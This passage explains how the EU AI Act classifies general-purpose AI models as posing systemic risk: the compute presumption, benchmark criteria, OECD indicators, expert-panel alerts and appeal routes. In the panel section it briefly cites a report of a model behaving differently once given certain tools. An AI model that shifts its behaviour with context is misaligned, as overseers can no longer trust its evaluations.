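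The presumption can be wrong, since a company might use a great deal of computing power on a mediocre model or build a very capable one with less. For the second case, the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the limit using further criteria, including the model's size, the quality and amount of its training data, its number of users, and its results on benchmarks and other evaluations. The evaluations can take into account how independently a model acts, how well it learns new tasks and which tools it can use.

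The Act sets no weights for these criteria and no cut score for the benchmarks. This lets the Commission adapt as benchmarks saturate, but developers can't calculate the result in advance. The boundary also moves because a model has to match the most advanced ones, so a system that would have qualified in 2024 might not qualify now. A score on something like Epoch's index, with its interval, could show how far a model is behind the leaders, but the Commission would still have to decide how large a gap rules a model out.

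The OECD considers its indicators particularly useful for putting the AI Act into practice. They could help officials track what AI in general can do, which the Act also requires. Using them for a particular model would first require raters to place it on the nine scales and the Commission to decide which levels amount to a systemic risk.

### An expert panel that can raise the alarm

Under the Act, the Commission appoints a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model belongs in the category, or that it poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the Commission a qualified alert, which must include the facts and the panel's reasons. The alert can lead the Commission to investigate, but the Commission, not the panel, then assigns the level.

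This division of labour suits expert panels, whose members can combine benchmark results with evidence no index includes, such as a report that a model behaved differently once it had access to certain tools. They only have to agree on whether there is good reason to look more closely, not on an exact level. The arrangement also helps catch dangers that nobody had in mind when writing the fixed criteria.

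Developers can contest the result. A company whose model exceeds the computing limit can argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects this argument, the model stays in the category. A company whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. It can also challenge the designation in the EU's courts.

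People who think the Commission has been too lenient have fewer options. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission that the model's developer has broken the rules. Members of the public who believe a model belongs in the category can send evidence to the Commission or the panel, but the Act doesn't give them a right to a new assessment.
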